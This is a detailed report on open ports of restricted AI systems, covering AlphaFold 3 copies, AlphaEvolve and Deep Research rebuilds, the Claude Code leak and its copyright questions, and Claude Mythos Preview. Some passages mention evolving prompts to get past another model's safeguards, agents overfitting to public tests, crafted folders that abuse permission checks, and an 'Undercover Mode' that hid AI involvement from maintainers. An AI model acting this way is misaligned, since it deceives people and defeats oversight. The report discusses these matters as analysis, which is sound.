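Boltz-2, which many of the same researchers released in June 2025, goes beyond copying AlphaFold 3 by also predicting how strongly a small molecule will bind to a protein. Passaro, Corso and colleagues (2025) report in *Boltz-2* that it approaches the accuracy of detailed physics simulations at this task and is at least 1,000 times more computationally efficient. For predicting structures, *Analysing open-source protein folding models for nanobody binding prediction* ranks Boltz-2 above Boltz-1 but slightly below AlphaFold 3.

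By 2026 open models had outperformed AlphaFold 3. Tamarind Bio, a company that runs such models for customers, tested ESMFold2, Protenix-v2 and OpenDDE on FoldBench and other data. Tamarind Bio's *The Open Models that Outperform AlphaFold3* confirms the developers' reports that these models did better than AlphaFold 3. The company has a commercial interest in such models, but it was sceptical at first because many earlier claims to have matched AlphaFold 3 had failed in independent tests.

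Drug companies are also improving OpenFold3 with private data. Only about 2% of the structures in public databases include a drug-like molecule, whereas drug companies have thousands of such structures of their own. Science News reports that five companies agreed to train separate copies of OpenFold3, each on 4,000 to 8,000 private structures. Apheris, a company in Berlin, combines the trained copies into one model without any of the five seeing the others' data. The companies couldn't do this with AlphaFold 3's weights because the licence forbids commercial use.

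Isomorphic has built a newer system, the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, which it uses internally and has not published. Google DeepMind's *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), a joint statement with Isomorphic, describes a unit that will use the engine to help governments and non-profits during outbreaks. The ports therefore give open access to what AlphaFold 3 could do in 2024, but not to the system its owners have since adopted.

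### Could someone misuse a structure predictor?

A structure predictor is less useful to an attacker than a model that designs new molecules. The user of a structure predictor has to supply the molecules, and it predicts only how they would fit together, not whether a virus would spread. Derek Lowe, a medicinal chemist whom GEN quotes, cautioned that a better structure doesn't lead directly to a drug, because it gives little information about toxicity or how a molecule will behave in the body. An attacker would face similar gaps between a predicted structure and something that works.

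Similar data and tools were also already public, which limited the risk the ports could add. The Protein Data Bank contained structures of proteins from viruses and other pathogens, and DeepMind had published about 200 million AlphaFold predictions. RoseTTAFold All-Atom, an earlier model from another group, could also predict the structures of proteins together with other molecules, though less accurately than AlphaFold 3. The ports mainly gave an attacker unlimited private use without DeepMind's filter.

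The bigger worry is what people might build from a predictor. Griffin and colleagues stress that AlphaFold is not a design tool, but they acknowledge that it helped advance protein design. Wankowicz and colleagues listed protein design among the benefits of AlphaFold 2's open code. One open design model, *BoltzGen*, creates new molecules that attach to a chosen target, which is valuable for making medicines. Its code and weights are free for anyone to use. Design models need their own reviews, because a finding that a predictor is safe doesn't show that a design model is safe too.

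In 2024 Griffin and colleagues knew of no credible report that anyone had used an AI design model to cause harm, or had tried to. As with GPT-2, some misuse could have gone unnoticed.

Many companies that make DNA to order check the sequences customers request, a safeguard that applies whichever model a customer used. However, Griffin and colleagues warn that design models might produce sequences that current checks miss. DeepMind is adapting its watermarking technology, which hides a recognisable signal in AI output, so that DNA companies could spot risky AI-generated sequences. Researchers at Princeton University have worked on watermarks for structure predictors. A watermark helps only with models that include one, and people who can change a model's code may be able to remove it.

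### Leaving out dangerous data: Evo 2

The Arc Institute in California and its partners used a different safeguard for Evo 2, a DNA model they released in 2025. They published the weights but left viruses that infect eukaryotes, the group that includes humans, other animals, plants and fungi, out of the training data. Evo 2 can write new DNA sequences as well as analyse existing ones, so there was more reason for caution than with AlphaFold 3. Developers of language models have tried the same approach with material about cyberattacks.

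The released model performed poorly on the excluded viruses, but in later tests, further training on the missing kind of data restored part of the ability. Leaving data out therefore makes misuse harder but doesn't prevent it, since anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough skill can continue the training. It also makes the model less useful to people who study those viruses to develop vaccines and treatments.

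## AlphaEvolve, Deep Research and the agents rebuilt from their descriptions

Rebuilding AlphaFold 3 meant training a new model. In 2025 developers copied two other restricted systems, AlphaEvolve and Deep Research, without training anything. AlphaEvolve is an agent Google DeepMind uses to improve algorithms, and Deep Research is OpenAI's agent for searching the web and writing up what it finds. Because both are agents, developers could write a new scaffold around an existing model. Public copies of each appeared within a week of its announcement.

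Google DeepMind announced AlphaEvolve on 14 May 2025 (*AlphaEvolve*, 2025). The company published a white paper on the method and many of the mathematical results, but did not release the code. It has since opened the system to customers, and Google Cloud's *AlphaEvolve API reference* explains how their programs can connect to it. The code therefore has commercial value, which is probably one reason the company keeps it private.

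### How AlphaEvolve works

AlphaEvolve searches for better programs by guided trial and error. The user supplies a starting program, which may be crude, and marks the parts that may change. The user also writes an evaluator, a program that runs each candidate and returns a score. The white paper, Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, sets out a loop that in simplified form looks like this:

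```
database = {starting program and its score}
repeat until the budget runs out:
    parent, examples = choose programs from database
    prompt = task + parent + examples + their scores
    edit = language model's reply to prompt
    child = parent with edit applied
    score = evaluator's result for child
    add child and score to database
return the program with the best score
```

Google DeepMind used two Gemini models for the edits. Gemini 2.0 Flash quickly produced many proposals, and the stronger Gemini 2.0 Pro occasionally supplied better ones. The models usually return only the lines to replace and their replacements, so they can work on long programs. Evaluators can begin with easy tests and drop candidates that fail them, which saves computing time.

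If AlphaEvolve always chose the highest-scoring program as the parent, it could get stuck making small changes to one idea. To maintain variety, its database draws on two older methods. One divides the programs into "islands" that develop separately and sometimes exchange their best members. The other, MAP-Elites, sorts programs by features such as length or running time and keeps the best of each kind, so an unusual program can survive even if its score is mediocre.

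The open agent *CodeEvolve* has a published rule for choosing which good programs to refine. It ranks them by score and makes the chance of selection proportional to 1/rank. With three programs, the best has a 55% chance of being chosen, the second 27% and the third 18%.

A standard test problem is to place 26 circles in a square with sides of length 1 so that the sum of their radii is as large as possible. *OpenEvolve*, the first well-known port, gives the main stages of its run on this problem. The starting program put circles in rings around a central one and scored about 1.87. After 10 generations the best program used a hexagonal pattern and scored 2.18, and after 100 it used a grid and scored 2.32. A simplified version of the decisive cycle would go as follows:

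1. The scaffold picks the grid program as the parent, along with a few other programs as examples.
2. It sends the model their code and scores and asks for an improvement.
3. The model proposes replacing the fixed grid with a call to a standard optimisation routine. This routine adjusts all 78 numbers (two coordinates and a radius for each circle) together.
4. The scaffold makes the edit and runs the new program, which outputs a packing.
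5. The evaluator checks the packing. Each circle must lie inside the square, so rᵢ ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 − rᵢ, and likewise for yᵢ. For each of the 325 pairs, the distance between the centres must be at least rᵢ + rⱼ. If every condition holds, the score is Σ rᵢ, here 2.634.
6. The program enters the database, where its high score makes it a likely parent for later cycles.

The evaluator keeps the model's mistakes from doing much harm. A language model may present a packing as valid when its circles overlap, but the evaluator will reject it.

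Novikov and colleagues tried AlphaEvolve on more than 50 mathematical problems. It matched the best known answer on about 75% and improved on it in about 20%. One of its programs found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the best general method since 1969 had needed 49. Google also used AlphaEvolve to find a new rule for assigning jobs to machines, which recovered an average of 0.7% of the company's computing resources.

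### What OpenEvolve's author had to supply

Asankhaya Sharma published OpenEvolve on 20 May 2025, six days after Google announced AlphaEvolve. The white paper made the structure easy to copy because it described each component, showed an example prompt and gave the format of the edits. It only named the two methods behind the database, however, and left out settings such as the number of islands. Google also did not disclose how much compute each result took.

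Sharma therefore had to choose the settings. The circle-packing run began with four islands and a population of 60 programs, and spent 70% of its effort refining good programs rather than exploring new ones. When progress stalled, Sharma changed these settings to five islands, 70 programs and 60%. Sharma also rewrote the instructions to suggest optimisation techniques, and the winning program used one, so part of the decisive idea came from a person. The models also differed from Google's, since the best combination for this problem included Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

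Records on this problem differ by tiny amounts, so the 0.04% gap to Google's figure was more significant than it sounds. AlphaEvolve had raised the best known sum from 2.6340 to 2.6358. OpenEvolve reached 2.634, roughly matching the earlier record but missing nearly all of AlphaEvolve's improvement. That was still impressive for a program built in under a week.

### Later ports and their claims to beat AlphaEvolve

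Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo, released ShinkaEvolve in September 2025. Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) report in *ShinkaEvolve* that the system beat AlphaEvolve's circle packing after trying only 150 programs, while similar systems usually needed thousands. Their three main changes to the loop were to favour parent programs that score well and have few children, reject new programs that are nearly identical to old ones, and learn during a run which of several models gives the most useful edits.

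Some of this efficiency came from the prompt. *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) points out that ShinkaEvolve's standard prompt included the best known score, 2.635, and recommended particular optimisation routines. ShinkaEvolve reached its published result in all three runs with that prompt, but in only one of three with a prompt that contained little expert knowledge.

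CodeEvolve, from researchers in Brazil and the United States, followed in October 2025. It matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported scores on five of nine problem instances, though the comparison has several weaknesses:

- AlphaEvolve's budget is unknown, so one system may have had far more attempts than the other.
- CodeEvolve reached all five results with Gemini 2.5 models, which are newer than those in the AlphaEvolve white paper. With the open-weight Qwen3-Coder-30B it reached three.
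- The wins were tiny and some of the losses were large. CodeEvolve's best packing of 26 circles was 0.005% better than AlphaEvolve's, but on one problem about functions (the second autocorrelation inequality) it fell about 8% short.

CodeEvolve had the best result on six of the nine instances in the matched test against OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, with three runs each on the same Qwen model. ShinkaEvolve's best circle packing in this test was 2.616, well below the 2.636 that its developers had obtained with other models and their own prompt. A scaffold's performance evidently depends heavily on the model and prompt used with it.

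### How much the search method matters

Gideoni and colleagues tested whether evolutionary search was needed at all by comparing ShinkaEvolve with two much simpler methods. The simplest, random sampling, asks a model for many independent programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling asks for a batch of programs, shows the model a random selection of those that ran successfully, and asks for another batch. Neither method favours high-scoring programs as parents. Every method used Gemini 2.5 models, the same basic instructions and a budget of $20 per problem.

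Sequential sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six of nine problems and AlphaEvolve's published score on four. Even random sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four. The circle-packing scores show how little separates the methods:

| Method | Sum of radii for 26 circles | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Best known before AlphaEvolve | 2.6340 | – |
| AlphaEvolve | 2.63586 | Not disclosed |
| OpenEvolve's first published run | 2.634 | Not reported |
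| ShinkaEvolve | 2.63598 | About $12 |
| CodeEvolve with an open-weight model | 2.63598 | About $6 to pass AlphaEvolve |
| Random sampling | 2.632 | $20 |
| Sequential sampling | 2.63590 | $20 |

How people formulated a problem mattered more than the search method. On one problem in mathematical analysis, AlphaEvolve had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521, and every method in the comparison matched it. When Gideoni and colleagues reformulated the problem so that the search covered a larger class of functions, every method reached 0.3482.

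These results conflict with AlphaEvolve's and CodeEvolve's own tests, in which the agents did worse with evolution switched off. The conflict may come partly from the choice of problem. A well-chosen optimisation routine can solve circle packing, and a good model may suggest one on its first attempt. The kissing-number problem is to find how many equal spheres can touch a central one. In 11 dimensions, AlphaEvolve found an arrangement of 593, while the $20 runs got no further than 438. Google's larger budget, expert advice or search method could each explain that gap. Whatever the cause, the ports' near-perfect circle packings are weak evidence that they equal AlphaEvolve on harder problems.

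In *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?*, Pelleriti, Nelaturu and colleagues (2026) examined 121 runs of four open agents, including OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve. About 30% of the lines of code that the models added were exact copies of lines deleted earlier in the run. The most common kind of edit only adjusted numerical settings, although changes to a program's structure or efficiency were more likely to raise its score.

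### Open Deep Research

OpenAI released Deep Research in early February 2025. It answers a question by searching the web, reading what it finds and deciding what to look for next. OpenAI published test scores but disclosed little about the scaffold. Hugging Face gave itself 24 hours to build a copy.

Hugging Face's *Open-source DeepResearch* (2025) describes the result. The team started with its own small library for building agents and added a text-only web browser and a file reader from Magentic-One, an open agent from Microsoft. It tested the copy on GAIA, a set of questions that usually take several steps to answer. One asks which fruits in a certain painting were on the October 1949 breakfast menu of an ocean liner, identified only as one that later served as a film prop.

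Open Deep Research answered 55.15% of the public validation questions correctly, against 67.36% for OpenAI's product and about 46% for Magentic-One. Many agents request one action at a time in a fixed data format. Much of Open Deep Research's success came from Hugging Face's decision to have the model write short programs that could combine several actions instead. When the team switched back to the fixed format and left the rest unchanged, the score fell to 33%, a larger drop than the 12-point gap between Open Deep Research and OpenAI's product.

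The copy was less open than its name suggests, because Hugging Face had replaced OpenAI's scaffold but still depended on OpenAI for the model. Futurism reports that the project's leader, Aymeric Roucher, said the agent had worked well with o1, a closed OpenAI model. The original used a version of the newer o3 model that OpenAI had trained for web tasks, according to The Decoder. Hugging Face also expected that its text-only browser was limiting the copy's performance. Because the model and the browser both differed, we can't judge the rebuilt scaffold from the 12-point gap.

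A benchmark score is also weak evidence that a program is easy, or even possible, to use. Several people complained under Hugging Face's post that the public demo failed after a long wait. In one case the agent had collected about 420,000 tokens of text for a model that could accept only 128,000.

Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, has since released Tongyi DeepResearch, an open model made for this kind of research, which Hugging Face had lacked. McConnon reports in *Deep research on a dime*, an article for IBM, that the model topped Hugging Face's list of most downloaded models. With such a model, a user can run the whole agent without depending on OpenAI.

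By 2026, users of open research agents could choose between an open-weight model and a stronger closed one. An open scaffold also benefits from new models without anyone rebuilding it. Starace's tests on GAIA showed that the choice of scaffold still matters.

### Ports written by AI

AI models have also reduced the work of porting. In January 2026 Google DeepMind researchers described PACEvolve, a revision of the AlphaEvolve method. In long runs, old and unhelpful material often fills the prompt, or the search settles on a few similar ideas. To address these problems, PACEvolve trims the record of past attempts, returns to an earlier point when progress stops, and adjusts how often islands share code.

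PACEvolve had no public code, so one developer built a version called OpenPACEvolve. The developer made the design decisions and directed Claude Opus 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro, which did much of the engineering. The maker of Claw-code, the rewrite of Anthropic's leaked coding agent, also used AI to produce it.

OpenPACEvolve's developer said it implements the paper's full method but announced it without test results. A coding agent can quickly turn a paper into a plausible program, but an error in the selection rule may make the search only slightly worse, which is hard to notice without careful tests. The agents in the *RECLAIM* experiments also did worst on papers that came without code. So far, AI has reduced the work of writing a port more clearly than the work of checking one.

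Even so, easier porting weakens a common form of restriction, in which a laboratory publishes a detailed method but withholds the code. This used to gain the laboratory some time, because a rival needed skilled engineers to rebuild the system. The delay is shorter when one person with two commercial models can do much of the work. Withholding the code protects a laboratory much better if the system also depends on private data, specially trained weights or very large amounts of computing.

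### Misuse and faster AI research

An evolutionary agent optimizes for whatever its evaluator rewards. An attacker could write an evaluator that rewards malicious code for escaping antivirus software, or prompts for getting past another model's safeguards. *OpenEvolve* includes an example that improves prompts instead of programs, though for an ordinary question-answering task. An attacker could also use a research agent to gather scattered personal details about someone for fraud or harassment. These misuses are plausible but undocumented.

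If a reimplementation sends its prompts to a commercial service, the model's owner can still intervene. But OpenEvolve also works with models on the user's own computer, where nobody else sees the requests.

The ports probably add little to this danger. The loop takes only a few lines to describe, and Google had published it before OpenEvolve appeared. Each of the simple methods that Gideoni and colleagues tested fits in a single file of code. Anyone who can write a good evaluator for an attack could also write the loop. Open Deep Research likewise reused tools that Microsoft had already released. A polished port does add some risk, because it saves time and spares less skilled users some errors.

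Another concern is that these agents can speed up AI research, including at organisations that do little work on safety. AlphaEvolve sped up a calculation used in training Gemini by 23% on average, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. Novikov and colleagues called such gains moderate and said each round of improvement took months.

ShinkaEvolve made similar methods publicly available. Lange and colleagues used it on mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small sub-networks but use only a few for each token. Developers add a penalty during training to keep the model from underusing some sub-networks. ShinkaEvolve found a new penalty that consistently outperformed a widely used one, including on a model about five times larger than the one used in the search.

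This experiment also shows how a lack of computing power limits a small group. Scoring each candidate meant training a model with 556 million parameters, so the researchers could run only 30 rounds. A company with more hardware can test more ideas on larger models, and a 1% saving is worth far more to it. Open ports therefore give everyone the method, but those with the most computing power can gain the most from it.

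Some apparent gains also disappear when retested. Lange and colleagues used ShinkaEvolve to design scaffolds for answering competition mathematics questions and reported that these beat simple designs. Gideoni and colleagues retested them with more repetitions and found no clear difference between ShinkaEvolve's scaffold and one found by random sampling. Both did worse than asking the model several times and taking the most common answer. The original search had tested each candidate only three times, so luck had influenced which one was selected.

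### The need for an automatic evaluator

According to Novikov and colleagues, AlphaEvolve's main limitation is that it needs an automated evaluator. The loop may require thousands of scores, too many for people to assign by hand. The evaluator doesn't have to be fast, since Google could divide about 100 hours of computing for a single candidate among many machines. But it must run without a person, which rules out most questions that need a laboratory experiment.

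Even where automatic scoring is possible, writing a good evaluator can take longer than the search. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of experts using AlphaEvolve, found that they spent many months working out which constraints and rewards led to valid solutions. They often discovered what they had failed to specify only when they saw the results.

A search can also exploit flaws in the evaluator. Pelleriti and colleagues scored programs that agents had improved on the public tests of programming contests against the private tests that decide the contest. Two of the four agents had overfitted on at least 30% of the problems, so their public gains did not carry over. On one problem, ShinkaEvolve's public score rose while its private result fell by 1,610 rating points, and OpenEvolve gained 1,606.

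*Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) replaces the numerical score with a language model that compares two programs and chooses the better one. In a circle-packing test where a small model both wrote and judged the programs, the variant with the full reward still did best, but it reached only 2.26. Stronger models may be better judges, but they can also miss the same errors as the model that wrote the program.

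The same limit applies to attackers. No program can quickly and reliably score how well a new pathogen would spread or whether a propaganda campaign would change votes, so an evolutionary agent can't directly optimise for either. Software attacks are much easier to score, because a computer can check within seconds whether an input has crashed a program or exposed a protected file.

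## Claude Code and the rewrites that followed its leak

The developers of OpenEvolve and Open Deep Research worked from what the original systems' owners had chosen to publish. Claw-code, a port of Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, started from source code that Anthropic had published by mistake. The leak gave claw-code's author far more detail than any paper would have, but also raised legal problems that the earlier ports mostly avoided.

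Claude Code runs in a programmer's terminal, where it reads and edits files and runs commands. Anthropic normally offers the program for download only in a compressed form that is very hard to read.

### The leak and the takedowns

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic uploaded version 2.1.88 of Claude Code to npm, a public registry for software packages. The package included a source map, a debugging file that links a compressed program to its readable source code. According to *Claude Code Source Leak*, a timeline by Kilo, which has a competing coding agent, the file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage that anyone could download. The archive held about 512,000 lines of TypeScript code in about 1,900 files.

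Chaofan Shou, a security researcher, found the file and posted about it on X. Within hours people had copied the code across GitHub. In Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026), a company spokesperson blames human error in packaging the release and says no sensitive customer data or credentials got out. Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reports that an early version of Claude Code had leaked in a similar way in February 2025.

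Anthropic responded by using the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a US law that lets copyright owners ask a website to remove infringing copies. No judge reviews the request first, and websites have a strong reason to comply quickly because doing so protects them from liability.

GitHub's rules made the takedown much broader than Anthropic intended. When a user copies a project on GitHub, the copy is called a fork, and GitHub tracks which project it came from. Under GitHub's *A Better DMCA Process*, a copyright owner has to investigate and name each infringing fork. But GitHub may disable a whole network of more than 100 repositories if the owner alleges that most of them infringe as much as the original. GitHub used this rule to disable 438 repositories after an earlier notice from Anthropic (GitHub, 2025) and about 8,100 this time.

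Many of the 8,100 contained nothing from the leak. Anthropic also has a public Claude Code repository for material such as examples and documentation, and developers who had forked it lost their copies. Boris Cherny, an Anthropic engineer, said this was unintentional, as PiunikaWeb (2026) reports. Within hours Anthropic narrowed its request to one repository and 96 forks, according to Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*. (The 8,100 in that title is the number of repositories affected, not of separate notices.)

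The takedowns made the code harder to find but did not get rid of it. Gitlawb, a hosting platform largely beyond the reach of US takedowns, publicly refused to remove its copy.

### Sigrid Jin's overnight port

Sigrid Jin, a Korean developer, was such a heavy user of Claude Code that The Wall Street Journal had written about him earlier that month. *Rewriting Project Claw Code* (instructkr, 2026), the project's early introduction, gives Jin's account of the port. He woke at 4 a.m. to news of the leak, and his girlfriend worried that Anthropic might sue him for having the code on his computer. He then rebuilt the core features in Python and published the result before sunrise. He used OpenAI's Codex with oh-my-codex, a program that coordinates Codex agents as they write and review code.

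Claw-code collected 50,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in about two hours and 100,000 within a day. The early Python version could list Claude Code's commands and tools and print a summary of the port's progress, but Jin acknowledged that it was not yet a full working replacement. This version was closer to an outline of Claude Code than a copy, so the stars reflected people's interest in the project, not what it could do. Many commentators nevertheless wrote that Jin had rewritten all of Claude Code overnight.

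The project has since become more substantial. Its developers switched to the programming language Rust, and UltraWorkers' *Claw Code*, the project's page as of mid-2026, records how closely the Rust version matches the original. By August, the instructions also covered connecting the software to models on the user's own computer.

### What the source revealed

The leak let researchers examine a leading commercial agent's scaffold in detail. In *Harness Engineering*, Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues (2026) compared the leaked source with the code of ten other agents. They found that the developers of every scaffold had to decide how to handle the same seven jobs, even if they chose to leave one out.

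| Job of the scaffold | How Claude Code does it |
|---|---|
| Alternate between asking the model and carrying out its requests | Runs safe actions such as searches together, and edits and commands one at a time |
| Communicate with the model | Uses Anthropic's models |
| Provide tools | Has 43, and loads some only when needed |
| Remember earlier work | Keeps notes in files, checks them against the actual code and tidies them when idle |
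| Control what the agent may do | Checks permissions and offers optional isolation |
| Coordinate several agents | Lets agents start others that reuse text the model has already processed |
| Let users add features | Supports plugins and "hooks", which run a user's commands automatically |

If the model issues calls to read three files and edit a fourth, Claude Code can read the three at the same time because reading changes nothing. Claude Code treats new tools as unsafe to run in parallel unless a programmer marks them as safe.

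Most of these half a million lines probably do little to help the model solve programming problems. Mini-SWE-agent, a research program with a core of about 100 lines, reportedly solved over 74% of a standard set of software-repair tasks, while Anthropic reported 72.7% for Claude Code. The two results came from different models at different times, so they don't show which scaffold is better. But Barbaste and colleagues found that most of the code in large commercial agents serves other purposes, such as safety and convenience. A rival could copy all of Claude Code's scaffold and gain little in problem-solving ability.

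Competitors could also learn from the scaffolds of Codex and Gemini CLI, which OpenAI and Google had already published. The information about Anthropic's plans was probably more valuable. The source contained 44 switches for unreleased features, including an assistant that keeps working in the background while the user is away. It also revealed a defence against rivals who collect Claude's traffic to train their own models. Claude Code could add descriptions of fake tools to its prompts to spoil the collected data, and a rival who knew this could try to filter them out.

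Barbaste and colleagues found that rivals imitated Claude Code more closely between April and July 2026. Codex adopted Claude Code's terms for hooks word for word, and OpenHands, an open agent, began reading Claude Code's plugin format. But users write hooks and plugins themselves, so rivals could have learned these formats without the leak.

The leak also revealed that Anthropic used Claude Code in an "Undercover Mode," which instructed it to leave out any mention of AI when contributing to public software projects. Critics saw this as deceiving the projects' maintainers. Others replied that the instructions were mostly meant to keep Anthropic's internal code names secret.

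### Attacks that used the leak

Zscaler, a security company, warned that attackers could study Claude Code's permission checks and build project folders that run commands or steal passwords when opened. Researchers had disclosed two flaws of this general kind in February, but according to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), Anthropic had fixed both before the leaked version. The leak could therefore make them easier to exploit only against people who had not updated, and undiscovered flaws were a greater concern.

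Readable source also helps defenders. Kilo describes a user who used Codex and the leaked code to find and fix a bug that was wasting tokens. Open-source projects get this kind of scrutiny gradually, while a leak gives attackers and defenders the whole program at once.

The best-documented harm came from criminals who used the leak as a lure to spread malware, which they could do without the source code. Zscaler found a GitHub repository that claimed to offer the leaked program with extra features and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The download installed Vidar, which steals information, and GhostSocks, which lets outsiders route internet traffic through the victim's computer. *Claude Code Packaging Error Remains a Lure in an Active Campaign* reports at least 533 downloads of the latest version, though it is unclear how many led to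 infections.

Trend Micro, another security company, found that the criminals began using Claude Code as a lure within 24 hours of the leak. They had been running the same operation since February, imitating more than 25 software brands, and would probably have used another name if Claude Code had not leaked. The attack is evidence that a famous leak attracts victims, but it does not show that publishing claw-code gave attackers a new ability.

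### Copyright and the change of language

Rewriting TypeScript code in Python doesn't by itself settle whether copyright applies, at least under US law, which governs most of the dispute. The technology writer Gergely Orosz oversimplified when he suggested, after claw-code appeared, that copyright probably doesn't apply to such a rewrite, though his view is popular.

Copyright protects the way an author expresses an idea but not the idea itself, so anyone may write an agent that runs searches in parallel and edits one at a time. The way Anthropic's programmers organized their code for this may be protected, unless the task left them little choice.

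A translation can be a derivative work, a new work based on an existing one, and the owner of the original has the right to decide who may make one. A French translation of an English novel normally needs permission even though nearly every word is different. Freire (2026), in *AI Code Leak Exposes The Fault Lines Of Copyright*, applies the same principle to software, where a Python version may infringe if it carries over protected expression from the TypeScript.

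To win a copyright case, Anthropic would have to prove that Jin copied from its code and that the result is substantially similar to the protected parts. Copying would be fairly easy to prove because Jin had access to the leaked source. Gregg and Koustenis (2026) explain in *512,000 Lines, One Night, Zero Permission* that courts judge similarity by a program's structure, sequence and organisation as well as its literal text.

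Some of Jin's own statements could help Anthropic here. He wrote that the port closely mirrored the original's top-level files, the names of its main parts and its lists of commands and tools. He also included a check that compared the port with a stored copy of the leaked source. A court might still decide that such names and lists are too functional to protect. The project has cited independent audits that found no Anthropic source code in it, but they do not settle whether its structure is too similar. Jenkins considers the question legally untested without a direct comparison of the two programs.

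### Why claw-code was not a clean-room project

Jin called claw-code a "clean-room" rewrite, but the method he described doesn't meet the usual definition. The law firm Reed Smith says clean-room work normally takes two teams, one to study the original and another to write the new code.

A US appeals court accepted a similar approach in 1992 in *Computer Associates v. Altai*. An employee had copied code into one of Altai's programs. Altai kept that person off the rewrite, locked the original code away and assigned programmers who had not worked on the version containing the copied code. The court found that the rewritten program did not infringe copyright. Jin, by contrast, had access to the original, and Gregg and Koustenis write that the AI doing the rewriting received the leaked source directly.

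Using separate teams gives a developer evidence that the second team created its code independently. Jin doesn't have that evidence, but a program doesn't infringe just because its developer didn't use separate teams. In principle, a developer could give the two teams' jobs to separate AI agents and show the original to only one. No court has decided whether that would be enough.

Jin could also argue fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. The Supreme Court accepted this defence in 2021, when it allowed Google to reuse programming interfaces from Oracle's Java. Freire thinks the defence would be much weaker for claw-code, which copies an unpublished program closely enough to compete with it. Critics pointed out that Anthropic relies on fair use to defend training its models on copyrighted books. But Anthropic could consistently oppose the defence for claw-code,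 because training a model on a book is different from rebuilding a competing product.

### Who wrote Claude Code?

Anthropic's copyright in Claude Code may be narrower than usual because AI wrote much of the program. Cherny has said that Claude Code wrote all of his recent contributions, and press reports put the AI-written share of the whole program at about 90%. *SDAD* (2026) cautions that no audited figure exists.

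US copyright requires a human author. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, an appeals court ruled in March 2025 that a work made solely by AI can't be copyrighted, and a year later the Supreme Court declined to review the case. Claude Code is different because people directed the work. Freire argues that Anthropic can still claim copyright in the parts that reflect its engineers' creative choices, such as how they selected, revised and arranged what the AI produced.

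This uncertainty probably helps people who rewrite the program more than those who copy it outright. A complete copy includes whatever the engineers contributed, whereas a rewrite might keep very little of it. The same rule may also leave Jin unable to stop others from copying claw-code if Codex made most of the creative choices in it.

### Trade secrets and contracts

A port that doesn't infringe copyright can still violate trade secret law, which protects valuable information that a company has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. In the Altai case, the court found that the rewritten code didn't infringe copyright but sent the trade secret claims back for further proceedings.

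In *The Claude Source Code Leak*, The Innovation Attorney (2026) argues that Anthropic's trade secret position is very weak. The company published the code itself, on a registry meant for public distribution, and had made a similar mistake in February 2025. People who downloaded the package got it the same way as any other customer. Anthropic's best remaining claim might be against a company that knew the leak was an accident and used the code to build a competing product. Gregg and Koustenis are less pessimistic and think a court would also consider Anthropic's overall security and how quickly it responded.

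Someone who has accepted a software company's terms can break them without infringing copyright. These terms commonly forbid customers to reverse engineer a product (work out its design from the finished program) or use it to build a competitor. Jin had presumably accepted Anthropic's terms as a customer, but a stranger who found the code on another website may never have agreed to anything. It is also debatable whether reading source code that the owner published counts as reverse engineering, but pasting the code into another company's AI tool might break a promise to keep it confidential.

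No court had ruled on any of these theories when claw-code became popular. Nobody had sued over the rewrite by 8 April 2026, and it was still online at the end of the month. Anthropic aimed its takedown notices at direct copies, so claw-code's survival on GitHub doesn't show that it is legal. Development continued in public through the summer.

### Ports made from papers

A developer who works only from a published paper avoids most of these problems. Asankhaya Sharma, for example, built OpenEvolve from Google DeepMind's description of AlphaEvolve, without having its code.

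| Legal risk | Port made from a paper | Rewrite of leaked code |
|---|---|---|
| Copyright | Low if the author has never seen the code, though copying the paper's text or pseudocode could infringe | Depends on how much protected expression the rewrite keeps |
| Trade secrets | None for what the owner chose to publish | Disputed, because the owner published by accident |
| Contract | Depends on whether the author accepted terms that restrict copying | The same, and the leaked software may have its own terms |
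| Patents | The port may infringe even if all its code is new | The same |

Reed Smith discusses a developer who wanted to replace chardet, a Python library whose licence restricted reuse of its code. He wrote a design document, opened an empty repository and told Anthropic's Claude to build the library without looking at the old source. The work took about five days, and the result was less than 1.3% similar to any earlier version. But Claude had already been exposed to chardet, so it was not like a programmer who had never seen the original.

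Sharma had little reason to worry about this, because AlphaEvolve's code had never been public. Many copies of Claude Code's source are now online, and future models may be trained on them. Even a developer who has never looked at the leak may then find it hard to prove that an AI-written port of Claude Code is independent.

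## Copies of the Claude Mythos Preview bug-finding system

A week after Claude Code's source leaked, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find unknown security flaws in widely used software and write working exploits for them. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but described the simple scaffold its researchers had put around it, and one of its partners later described a more elaborate one. Outsiders rebuilt this kind of scaffold around public models within weeks, and one developer tried to guess the design of the model itself.

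### What Anthropic withheld and who received access

Anthropic never publishes the weights of its Claude models, but it normally sells access to them. It gave access to Mythos Preview only to members of Project Glasswing, a programme for finding and fixing flaws in important software. Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (7 April 2026), lists 11 outside launch partners: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups.

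On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations from more than 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. In October it moved the members into a broader programme with three levels of access for security professionals. By then the public could use a related model. According to *How to Use Claude Mythos*, an unofficial guide from mythos.one, Anthropic describes the public Claude Fable 5.1 and the restricted Claude Mythos 5.1 as the same model with different safeguards.

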